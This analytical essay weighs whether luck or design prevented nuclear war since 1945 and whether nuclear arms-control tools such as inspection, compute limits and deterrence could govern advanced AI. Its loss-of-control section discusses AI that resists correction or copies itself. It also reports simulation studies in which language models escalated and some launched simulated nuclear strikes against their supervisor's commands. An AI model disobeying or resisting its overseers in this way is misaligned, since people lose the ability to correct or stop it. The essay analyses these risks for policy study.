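A government can leave a treaty with a few months' notice or let it expire, and it can stop inspections in a day. Warheads removed from missiles can be put back. American Minuteman missiles, which once carried three warheads each, now carry one, and the Air Force is ready to add more if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*. The treaties never required either side to destroy its warheads. Even dismantling a warhead leaves its plutonium core, the hardest part to make, and the United States still stores about 20,000 cores from old weapons.

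Missiles, silos and submarines take much longer to replace. The new American land-based missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original budget, and Russia's new heavy missile is more than eight years late. So the launchers that Nunn and Lugar's program cut up would be slow and expensive to rebuild, even though relations are now as bad as in the early 1980s. But neither country needs those launchers to add hundreds of warheads to the missiles it already has.

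None of the three former Soviet republics that gave up their nuclear weapons has rebuilt an arsenal, and Ukraine could not simply take its warheads back when Russia broke its 1994 promises. Belarus, now a close Russian ally, dropped its constitutional commitment to being free of nuclear weapons in 2022. Russia has since stationed Oreshnik missiles there and is building facilities for nuclear warheads that would remain under Russian control.

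## The dispute since 1962 over whether survival was luck or design

By late 2026 the treaties limiting the largest nuclear arsenals had lapsed, but nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. That record is more reassuring if good decisions and working safeguards prevented a war, because they may do so again. If chance prevented it, another crisis could end badly even if everyone behaves as well as before.

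Participants in the Cuban missile crisis never agreed on whether the world survived it by luck or design. Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the risk of nuclear war at one in 100, and Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, recalled no "real risk of a nuclear exchange", according to Hellman. Dean Acheson, by then an outside adviser to Kennedy, credited "plain dumb luck". McNamara argued against that view for years before adopting it.

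### What counts as luck

An outcome is due to luck if neither leaders' choices nor safeguards explain it. Kennedy's refusal to bomb a Soviet missile site in Cuba was a choice, and a coded lock that stops a thief from arming a warhead is a safeguard. The delay of the captain's order on the submarine B-59 was luck, because it happened when a signals officer blocked the stairway, which nobody had planned.

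*What Luck Has to Do With It* (Kalanyos 2025) defines luck similarly, as what remains when risk management fails to stop an incident and something else keeps it from escalating. Kalanyos adds that luck, unlike risk, cannot be calculated, and criticizes scholars who attach probabilities to it. That goes too far, because a driver who skids across a road and misses the oncoming traffic is lucky, yet we can still estimate how often such drivers crash.

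Individual judgment is harder to classify as luck or design. Stanislav Petrov chose to distrust the Soviet missile alarm in 1983, but he was on duty partly by chance. A useful test is whether the outcome would probably have been the same with someone else in the post. If so, the system worked; otherwise, the outcome depended on luck even though the officer chose well.

### Pelopidas on overconfidence

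Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, argues that scholars have neglected luck and that this makes governments too confident. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he attributes many misconceptions to scholars who extrapolate from theories of how nuclear rivals should behave, and he challenges the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. His evidence comes from French records of the Cuban missile crisis, and he considers France an especially clear case of overconfidence. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, he adds that scholarship suffers from a "survivability bias" because it draws on a past in which no crisis ended in nuclear war.

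Overconfidence is dangerous because a leader who thinks a crisis is controllable has less reason to avoid one. Schelling had described brinkmanship as deliberately letting a situation get somewhat out of hand so that the other side backs down first. Leaders who do this need some idea of how large the risk is. Kennedy could not have judged it well, because he did not know about all the Soviet nuclear weapons in and around Cuba.

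But overconfidence does not explain everything Kennedy did. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, doubts that the danger was as great as Kennedy believed, but finds it sobering that a president would start a confrontation he thought was so dangerous.

### Can an organization be safe enough?

Safety researchers disagree about how far good organization can prevent disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex (parts interact in ways nobody expects) and tightly coupled (one failure quickly causes others).

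High reliability theorists are more optimistic. They accept that people are not perfectly rational, but they think a well-designed organization can make up for human weaknesses. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions they consider important, including leaders who put safety first, constant training, backup systems, and enough authority for the people closest to a problem to act on it. Such organizations also learn from their mistakes.

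In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used American nuclear forces to compare the two theories. They were a hard test for Perrow's pessimism, because they had ample money, strict discipline and every reason to avoid an accident. Sagan still found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder and shot at it. The alarm he set off rang incorrectly at an airfield in Wisconsin, signaling that war had begun. Pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

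*Limits of safety*, a summary of a conference talk on the same research, gives three reasons for such failures. Backup devices can share a hidden weakness, failures spread quickly, and people protecting their own interests are slow to learn from near-accidents.

Backups provide much less protection when they can fail together. If three independent checks each miss one false alarm in 100, all three will miss only one in a million. But if a single fault disables all three in one case out of 1,000, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than the designers expected.

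Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also doubt that the high reliability findings apply well to complex, high-risk systems. But normal accident theory does not predict how often catastrophes will happen. An accident could be "normal" whether it happens once in a century or once in ten thousand years, and the danger is very different in each case. Sagan thought luck had played a part in 1962 but did not want to overstate its role.

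### The case for design

Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, had defended nuclear weapons as moral and cost-effective in *In Defense of Deterrence* (2011). In *"On The Brink"—Really?* (2017), he reviewed the known incidents and concluded that none since 1945 had brought the world close to nuclear war. In his view, leaders were cautious and the safeguards worked.

The political scientist John Mueller also credits caution, but he traces it to the Second World War rather than to nuclear weapons. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that the war had already taught the major powers how terrible another would be, and that the superpowers were fairly content with the settlement that followed. If Mueller is right, neither side wanted a major war, so avoiding one took less luck than it seems.

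The historian Gavin is similarly skeptical of nuclear alarm. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), he suggests that the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

Deterrence cannot easily explain why nuclear powers have not used nuclear weapons since 1945 against countries without them. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that a moral norm had developed over that period, making nuclear use seem unacceptable to American leaders even where nobody could retaliate in kind.

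The record partly supports the view that a taboo has kept leaders from using nuclear weapons. In *Historical Case Study*, the political scientist Bennett lists twelve episodes after 1945 in which leaders or senior commanders contemplated nuclear use. General Douglas MacArthur repeatedly asked for permission to use nuclear weapons in Korea, and General William Westmoreland ordered a secret study of nuclear options in Vietnam in 1968. In 1973 the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, rejected her defense minister's request to prepare a demonstration explosion. Nobody went ahead, which is consistent with a taboo. But commanders kept raising the option, and leaders had other reasons for restraint, such as the lack of suitable targets and the fear of drawing in the Soviet Union or China.

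Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019) gives deterrence only part of the credit for the long period without nuclear use. That seems right, but neither deterrence nor a taboo on using nuclear weapons offers much protection against a false alarm. An officer who believes missiles are already on their way may think firing back is necessary and justified.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995

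On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian warning center, showed a large Soviet missile attack. It was a training exercise that had got into the live warning system. *Close calls* (Westberg, 2016) reports that crews began preparing missiles and bombers, and that the mistake took six minutes to become obvious. Radars and satellites had detected no missiles.

NORAD introduced procedures to keep training exercises off the live system, but it had another false alarm on 3 June 1980. Westberg, who campaigns against nuclear weapons, describes this as the same mistake repeated. Lewis and colleagues attribute it to a faulty computer chip, which the new procedures could not have prevented. Their explanation supports Perrow's view that organizations tend to fix the last accident and then have a different one. But officers again checked the warning against the sensors and found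 no sign of an attack.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising off Norway and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The rocket was soon clearly heading away from Russia. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, used the briefcase that allows the president to order a nuclear strike.

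Lewis and colleagues examined 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 for Chatham House, a British research institute, and concluded that the risk of nuclear use was higher than most people had thought. They found that individuals had several times prevented disaster by disobeying orders or procedures. They attribute five of the incidents, including two crises between India and Pakistan, at least partly to the escalation of a conflict.

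Their study also describes lax practices since the Cold War. In August 2007 an American bomber carried six nuclear cruise missiles between two bases, apparently without the crew's knowledge. Several checks must have failed for this to happen, though the weapons were not close to exploding.

### Why both sides cite the same errors

In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018), Baum, de Neufville and Barrett collected 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. They did not rate how close each had come, because experts disagree too much. They contrasted the Chatham House study with Tertrais, who saw no real danger in much the same history.

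The disagreement persists because a caught error is evidence both that something went wrong and that something stopped it. Weiner (2023) observes that accounts of nuclear accidents usually suggest that deterrence "fails safe" because level-headed people and technical safeguards prevent a launch. The alternative is that launches were avoided by coincidence.

Counting the incidents does not settle the matter. Suppose historians know of n errors in 81 years, and none led to war. The estimated number of errors each year is n/81. For a large n, the highest failure rate per error that is still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is about 3/n. Multiplying the two gives the highest plausible yearly risk:

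(n ÷ 81) × (3 ÷ n) = 3 ÷ 81 ≈ 3.7%

If historians discover another 60 caught errors, we learn that errors were more common than we thought, but also that safeguards caught more of them. These two effects cancel out if the errors are similar and independent. They are not, but this simplified case illustrates why a longer list of near misses does not in itself show that the danger was greater.

The list is also unreliable. Bennett notes that governments have strong reasons to hide close calls, so the known cases are only a lower bound. The essay *the chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* points out that American documents may stay secret for 25 years and that other nuclear states are less open. Secrecy could therefore partly explain a fall in known incidents since the 1990s. Bennett's own definition, however, inflates the count by including cases in which a leader raised the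 alert level only as a precaution.

A more useful question is what would have stopped each error if the person who caught it had missed it. During the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could compare the warning with separate sensors, and only the president could have ordered an attack, so these cases are better evidence for design. The flight from Alaska to protect the lost U-2 in October 1962 is better evidence for luck, because only discipline and distance kept the pilots from firing their nuclear missiles.

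### What 81 peaceful years can show

Statistics can at least rule out some estimates. If the yearly risk of nuclear war, p, has been constant since 1945, the chance of 81 years without one is (1−p)⁸¹. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1−p)⁸¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.6%

If the risk of nuclear war had been above about 3.6% a year, the chance of going 81 years without one would have been less than one in twenty. At 10% a year, it would have been about one in 5,000. The record doesn't rule out any lower risk, because even a risk of zero would have produced 81 years without nuclear war.

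The long period without nuclear war does little to narrow the range of risk estimates in dispute. Such a period is only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 1%, so someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now favor the lower one by about two to one. That is some evidence for safety, but too little to rely on when civilization is at stake.

### Hellman's coin

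Hellman tries to learn more from the record by looking at how close each year came to nuclear war. He compares each year to a coin toss, with heads meaning war. When he wrote, about 66 years after 1955, when both superpowers had large arsenals, the coin had landed tails 66 times in a row. But he argues that in 1962 it teetered on its edge before falling, which makes the record different from one in which the coin landed flat every time.

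His other example is the Concorde, a supersonic airliner whose first fatal crash was in July 2000. A tire hit debris and burst, damaging a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel started a fire that brought down the aircraft. Concordes had been bursting tires at least ten times as often as ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had punctured a tank. Investigators could have seen the danger before anyone died by studying how often tires burst and punctured tanks.

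Hellman estimates the yearly risk of nuclear war at roughly 1%, meaning between about a third of a percent and 3%. He chose a figure between 10%, which he considers too high because the world has survived for so long, and 0.1%, which he considers too low. At 0.1%, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a catastrophe became likely. With one crisis like Cuba every 66 years, that period would include about 15 such crises, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

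The argument for the lower limit depends on how dangerous each crisis would be.

| Chance that one such crisis leads to nuclear war | Chance that at least one of 15 does | Yearly risk, with one crisis every 66 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy's estimate for 1962) | 14% | 0.015% |
| 10% | 79% | 0.15% |
| 33% (Kennedy's lower figure) | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% (Kennedy's higher figure) | over 99.9% | 0.76% |

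If Bundy was right, major crises add far less than 0.1% a year to the risk of nuclear war. Even Kennedy's higher figure implies less than 1% a year, and he was estimating the chance of war, which might have stayed conventional. To reach 1%, Hellman would need to add the risk from smaller crises and accidents. He suggests doing this but has not done it in detail.

The rate of crises is just as uncertain. One event in 66 years is statistically compatible with a true average anywhere from one every 12 years to one every 2,600 years. Hellman thinks the risk has varied greatly, but he assumes it is constant because nobody can predict when the next dangerous period will come.

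Some of Hellman's figures for individual steps are little more than placeholders, because he bases them on how the people in a single argument divided, which cannot establish how most officers would behave. He suggests that the chance of B-59 firing its torpedo was around 25%, since one of the two officers involved reportedly wanted to use it. He reasons similarly about a dispute at Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, when a British general refused an American superior's order that might have led to fighting with Russian troops. Because one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking, Hellman suggests starting with a 50% chance that another general would have agreed.

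Hellman's method is still better than counting peaceful years, because it shows what we would need to know. His 1% is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is also consistent with a figure several times smaller.

### Would anyone be here to notice?

Another objection to relying on the peaceful record is that nobody would be alive to study a catastrophe that had killed everyone, so every observer will find a past without one, however dangerous that past was. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this leads people to underestimate the risk of disasters that can cause extinction, such as a very large asteroid impact.

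Suppose 1,000 planets have intelligent life. Each has a 50% chance of a catastrophe, and a catastrophe leaves survivors only 10% of the time. About 500 planets avoid a catastrophe and another 50 have survivors. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, only 50, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. Observers who took 9% as the true rate would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than five.

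The philosopher Teruji Thomas replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that a clean record is still evidence of low risk. Observers know their history and also that they survived, which was more likely if the risk was low. All of 1,000 completely safe planets would have observers with a clean record, but only 500 of the dangerous planets do. An observer with a clean record should therefore favor the safe group by two to one, as ordinary statistics would suggest. The record seems almost worthless as evidence in the shadow argument because that argument is restricted to planets that still have observers, where a clean record is 100% likely in the safe group and 91% likely in the dangerous one.

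Thomas has the better argument, although philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, especially if the universe contains very many inhabited planets. The dispute matters less for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave observers. Hellman cites studies in which a war between India and Pakistan kills up to a billion people, mostly by darkening the sky and ruining harvests, but billions of others would still know it had happened.

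Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year and one such war in ten kills everyone. The chance of 81 peaceful years is 44%. Among the possible worlds that still have observers, 47% have a peaceful record, which is hardly different. The difference is somewhat larger if we count people instead of worlds, since a war would leave fewer of them, but it is still far too small to make the peaceful record meaningless.

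### Luck within crises, caution between them

Kennedy's and Khrushchev's choices explain much of the outcome in October 1962, but they do not explain why no pilot or submarine captain used a nuclear weapon without orders from either leader. Tertrais is therefore too confident in the safeguards in place that month. His view is stronger for the false alarms at NORAD, which officers identified by checking other sensors at a time when neither side expected an attack.

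The better evidence for design may be that in the 64 years since the Cuban crisis, no American, Soviet or Russian leader has let a confrontation go as far, though some later crises were serious. After 1962 leaders knew how little they had controlled, and most avoided taking that risk again. That restraint was a choice, and it can lapse when people who remember the danger are no longer in charge.

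## Nuclear control as a model for AI, and where it fails

People who want governments to control advanced AI often look to the nuclear record for a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that record. These works consistently stress how different the two technologies are. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology that companies sell for ordinary work.

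Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and stability for describing a dangerous rivalry, as well as warnings about what not to try. Because serious officials once proposed handing atomic energy to a world authority, people can suggest something equally drastic for AI without sounding absurd.

The concepts can help even when they lead to a different answer for AI. Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. In their model, spending on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner, and the danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched. In nuclear talks, by contrast, near-equality helped. The Soviets refused a missile freeze in 1964, when they were far behind, but accepted one in 1972,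 when the two sides were nearly equal.

Nuclear remedies are harder to apply to AI than nuclear concepts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defends the nuclear model partly because no other field has such a long record of hostile superpowers agreeing on ways to check each other. But each nuclear remedy worked under particular conditions that may not exist for AI.

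### Common ownership

As designed, the 1946 plan for an international authority needed three conditions. Every route to a bomb began with uranium, the American government controlled the only working program, and hardly anyone used atomic energy yet, so the authority could have taken over the industry while it was still small. The plan failed, so it can't show what makes common ownership succeed.

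Private firms now lead AI development. At a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026, participants compared more than $400 billion of investment in AI data centers with less than $50 billion, in today's money, for the Manhattan Project. Several objected to Washington's habit of invoking the project as a model, because the government is not the main builder of AI systems. The government would have to take these systems from their owners before it could hand them to anyone else. It would also be taking over services that people already use, whereas in 1946 the benefits of atomic power still lay in the future.

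The consultants of 1946 also counted on a year's warning if a government seized an international plant, because the government would still have to produce the fissile material and build the bombs. But a government that seized an international data center might find finished models on the computers and start using them within days.

Fairness would be a problem too. Hatz cites Boudreaux's conclusion that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union believed the Baruch Plan would. A narrow lead in AI might make equal terms easier to offer than they were during the American nuclear monopoly. Some researchers have revived the 1946 idea, but none has found a modern precedent for giving up so much sovereignty.

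### Fissile material and compute

Since nobody can lock up an algorithm, many proposals focus on compute, the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. According to Hatz's summary, Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control chips because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Large data centers are also hard to hide. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says they produce so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground.

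According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, no state is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under full IAEA safeguards. But seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and several of them built secret facilities that the safeguards were not designed to find. The strongest versions of inspection have had no known major failures, though few governments have tried to cheat under them.

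Baker proposes building a mechanism into advanced AI chips, such as a tamper-evident log of what each chip has done. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and check the logs. They could then tell, without seeing the model itself, whether anyone had carried out a forbidden training run. Under New START, nuclear inspectors similarly looked inside the front end of a missile while a soft cover hid the warheads, so they could count the warheads without learning their design.

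Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, expresses "qualified optimism" that inspection could work. Baker expects the difficulties to be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame, provided that engineers first develop secure and affordable checks and governments set up a limited system that they can expand later. But Baker doubts that governments yet worry enough about AI to pay as much for inspection as they did for nuclear weapons.

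The design of the chips matters because of the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector at a missile base may learn how to target it, but one with access to a developer's computers might be able to steal the model. Developers will therefore tolerate very little inspection unless the equipment limits what inspectors can see. A reliable log would let inspectors detect cheating without seeing much else, which would make more agreements possible.

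Even good logs would not show how much computing makes a model dangerous. Panda writes in his essay for the roundtable that "fissile material is not compute", because physics sets a rough minimum for the material in a bomb and nothing comparable exists for AI. The IAEA can plan its inspections around 8 kg of plutonium, but nobody knows the equivalent amount of computing, which depends on the data, the training methods and the design of the system.

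Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want to cap the computing that developers may use for training, acknowledge that more efficient methods would soon make any fixed cap out of date. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, and governments set the cap at 10²⁵ operations, a figure that some regulatory proposals use. After three years, developers could legally train a model that would have required 8 × 10²⁵ operations when the cap began. To keep allowing only the original level of ability, governments would have to lower the cap to 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations. By then, many more organizations would own enough chips to exceed the lower cap.

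One surprise of this kind came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less than its American rivals. Its developers gave part of the credit to better algorithms. Senior American officials said they had not expected it, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

AI models also differ from plutonium in that they can be copied. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but a thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and leave the original in place. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it. Controls on compute are therefore much better suited to slowing the development of the next frontier model than to containing one that has already been trained.

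Inspectors would have fewer clues, too. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can find in samples, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that there is not yet a measurement that experts generally accept for telling a dangerous AI model from a safe one. Researchers are studying how these models work internally, but their methods are not mature enough to settle a dispute between governments.

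### Were the nuclear lines any more natural?

One reply is that the comparison makes nuclear control look better than it was. Some historians, including Gabrielle Hecht, argue that politics as well as physics decided what counted as "nuclear". Baker's account of the IAEA negotiations supports this view. Major producers of uranium and thorium opposed safeguards on mining and ore processing, and negotiators compromised on where in the supply chain inspection would begin.

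Other nuclear rules were just as artificial, such as the IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material and START I's rule that counted a bomber full of bombs as one warhead. These rules worked because both sides could apply them, even though they described the weapons inaccurately.

Governments could do the same for AI. They might agree to treat every data center above a certain size as a training site, whatever its owner says. Al Ramiah and colleagues are right to prefer an imperfect but measurable number to a perfect definition that no one can measure. But their point applies only partly to AI. A negotiated nuclear threshold stayed useful for decades because the same amount of plutonium remained about as dangerous, while the same amount of computing trains a more capable model every year.

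### An IAEA for AI

Many of the works in Hatz's review discuss the IAEA as a model for an AI agency, and most stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. An AI agency would also have to keep track of fast-changing software held by private companies, while governments disagreed about how dangerous it was. Several authors instead expect a patchwork of bodies with functions borrowed from aviation, climate science and other fields.

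These criticisms are mostly fair, but they compare AI with an agency that took decades to develop. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. In its early years, governments would have seen short-notice inspections as an unacceptable breach of sovereignty. The agency gained clear authority to look for secret sites in 1997, forty years after it opened and six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret program.

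An AI agency could also start small, perhaps with a register of large data centers. The IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection equipment, by majority vote, but those that each country had to ratify took years longer and still don't apply everywhere. Baker concludes from this slow growth that the founders of an AI agency should give it flexible powers at the start. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission change its computing thresholds without a full vote of Parliament.

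### Thirty months of talks

SALT I took about 30 months, from November 1969 to May 1972. METR (November 2026), in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", estimated that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task by how long a skilled person would need, and counts the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If the trend continued through negotiations as long as SALT I, that length would double about eight times:

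30 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 8.3, and 2^8.3 ≈ 320

The best public models were completing tasks of up to 27 hours. A 320-fold increase would bring that to roughly 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, and a model's danger does not rise in exact proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete. But by the end of negotiations, diplomats would probably be dealing with very different systems from the ones they first discussed.

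During the SALT I talks, the Soviet Union added about 500 land-based missiles, increasing its force by less than half. Even at that pace, the negotiators did not control the most important new technology in time, because the United States began deploying missiles with several warheads before the talks ended.

Some nuclear agreements came quickly. Negotiators finished the 1963 test ban in ten days, about a tenth of METR's doubling time, but only after five years of argument and by leaving out underground tests, which would have required inspectors to verify. In 1991 Gorbachev matched Bush's withdrawal of short-range weapons in just over a week, without any inspections. Rivals can evidently move fast when they want the same thing and are willing to forgo verification. Detailed inspection systems took much longer, and a limit on AI training would need one.

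### Who would trade what?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Panda thinks a bargain on AI between the leading countries, those close behind them, and those with little AI of their own would be "a tall task".

Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, which Hatz describes, participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits broadly and jointly withhold essential inputs, such as advanced chips, from countries that did not join. A country without frontier AI would give up the chance to build it in return for access to other countries' models. The United States and China would have to limit their own developers, or other countries would have little reason to accept a permanent disadvantage.

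Access to peaceful technology was a more valuable offer in 1968 than it would be for AI today. Most countries could not build a reactor without help, but people almost anywhere can now pay to use an AI model, and some companies give their models away. A guarantee of continued access might be worth more, because a country that relies on foreign AI could be cut off in a dispute.

The benefits of AI are also harder to share safely than those of nuclear power. Ordinary reactor fuel cannot explode, so a supplier can help a country generate electricity without giving it bomb material. The same AI model may help one user secure a computer network and another break into it. Roundtable participants noted that a wide range of people can misuse AI, including by tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

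The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests a way to bring private firms under inspection. Non-nuclear states feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered to accept IAEA safeguards on their own commercial plants. The United States and China could similarly open some of their companies' data centers to inspection first.

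The major powers would need a reason to make a broad agreement on AI. The superpowers wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty when each could already destroy the other and both stood to gain from keeping the number of nuclear states low. Boudreaux, in Hatz's summary, thinks a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

### Deterrence without a plateau

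Once a government had second-strike forces, which could survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, more weapons added little to its security. It could have fewer than its rival and still deter an attack. Both superpowers kept building anyway, but they could accept limits without losing that deterrent.

AI has no obvious plateau. A better model can help researchers build the next one, so a government can't easily tell how large a gap between rivals is safe. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with sole control of superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work) could invent weapons fast enough to dominate everyone else, and might even overcome nuclear deterrence. Participants in the roundtable worried about the nearer-term risk that AI could help an attacker find hidden nuclear forces.

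Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that anyone will get such a sudden advantage. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and thinks new discoveries will still take years to test and manufacture. A Lawfare article also predicts little reward for a temporary lead, because digital technology is fairly easy to copy. If they are right, falling behind is less dangerous, but rivals in a competition with "no finish line" would still have no natural point at which to stop.

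In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce superintelligence. It might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, escalate to physical attacks on data centers. The clearest line a rival must not cross is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved.

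The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but Mazarr, who works at RAND, says MAIM "inverts the true logic" of it. Cold War deterrence held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able and ready to strike first. Data centers are valuable, exposed and few enough to target, much like the bombers Wohlstetter worried about in 1958.

Mazarr also doubts that the threat is believable. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Each could also answer an attack on its territory with nuclear weapons.

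A government would also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service and alarm Washington for no reason, or it might make a breakthrough in algorithms that satellites could not detect. An AI breakthrough would leave no physical evidence like the radioactive debris that American aircraft collected from the first Soviet bomb in 1949, and even that debris did not convince some officials.

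High stakes make this uncertainty more dangerous. Suppose a government thinks a rival's superintelligence would be ten times as bad as the war a preventive attack might cause. If it compares only expected losses, it will attack as soon as it puts the chance of an imminent breakthrough above 10%. Even if its estimates were accurate, about nine in ten attacks launched just above that threshold would hit a project that was not about to succeed.

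Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that governments will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects with or without a doctrine, so governments should discuss the limits in advance and agree on smaller steps before larger ones. They point out that deterrence can work without exact lines, as it apparently has against cyberattacks on the American power grid. They also present MAIM as a way to gain a few years until governments can verify an agreement.

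Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is one of the critics Hendrycks and Khoja answer. He and Oscar Delaney questioned whether either country could get a decisive lead when the two were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think fully automated research could turn a small lead into an enormous one, probably over months or years, which would give a rival time to respond.

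They are probably right that the temptation to sabotage exists in any case, but that is a better argument for making sabotage less rewarding than for organizing a standoff around it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes to do this by making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand attack. That resilience is much closer to what steadied the nuclear rivalry than a standoff over sabotage would be.

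Making AI projects resilient also carries risks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a rival that still wanted to stop one could only threaten it with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Outsiders who cannot interrupt a project also cannot stop it if its developers lose control of it.

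### Loss of control

Nuclear controls guard against people who might attack, make mistakes or steal. A warhead has no aims of its own and does not resist being dismantled. A sufficiently advanced AI system might pursue goals its developers did not intend and resist their attempts to correct it. Two governments could therefore comply with an agreement in good faith and still lose control of a system it allowed.

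Deterrence offers little help against an AI system that could copy itself and secure its own computing power. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence requires an adversary that weighs threats and changes its behavior to avoid punishment. Such a system might have no reason to respond to sanctions or military threats.

Technical safeguards would also be harder to make secure for AI. A coded lock on a nuclear weapon has to stop a thief or a disobedient officer, but a lock on an AI system might also have to hold against the system itself, which may be very good at finding flaws in software. Ding, another author in Hatz's review, studied when nuclear rivals shared safety technology and found that they needed more trust to share complex devices, because explaining them could expose secrets. AI safeguards are likely to be complex, so rivals may need similar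 trust to share them.

Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Because the situations were invented and nothing was at stake, the results are weak evidence of how often real systems would disobey, but they do show that an instruction alone is not a reliable safeguard.

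Inspection could enforce a safety rule only if experts knew what the rule should be. Baker suggests, for example, that developers might have to stop training a model when its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level. Inspectors could check the test results, but a model that stayed below that level might be uncontrollable in some other way. Governments also can't count on solving the problem at the last moment. Hatz summarizes a study of the Manhattan Project by Ord, who expects that rival teams would be close behind even under wartime secrecy, so the leader would have very little time to work on safety before they caught up.

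The danger of losing control of AI also gives rivals a reason to cooperate. A country that won a nuclear arms race could expect to keep control of its own bombs, but the winner of an AI race might lose control of its own systems and be their first victim. In 1971 the superpowers agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents because neither could gain from one. A similar interest could support an agreement on AI, but only if both governments believed the danger was real, which is much more disputed than the danger of the bomb was after Hiroshima.

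| Nuclear remedy | Condition it depended on | AI counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common ownership (proposed in 1946, never tried) | Governments control the technology before an industry exists | Private firms lead, and people already use the products |
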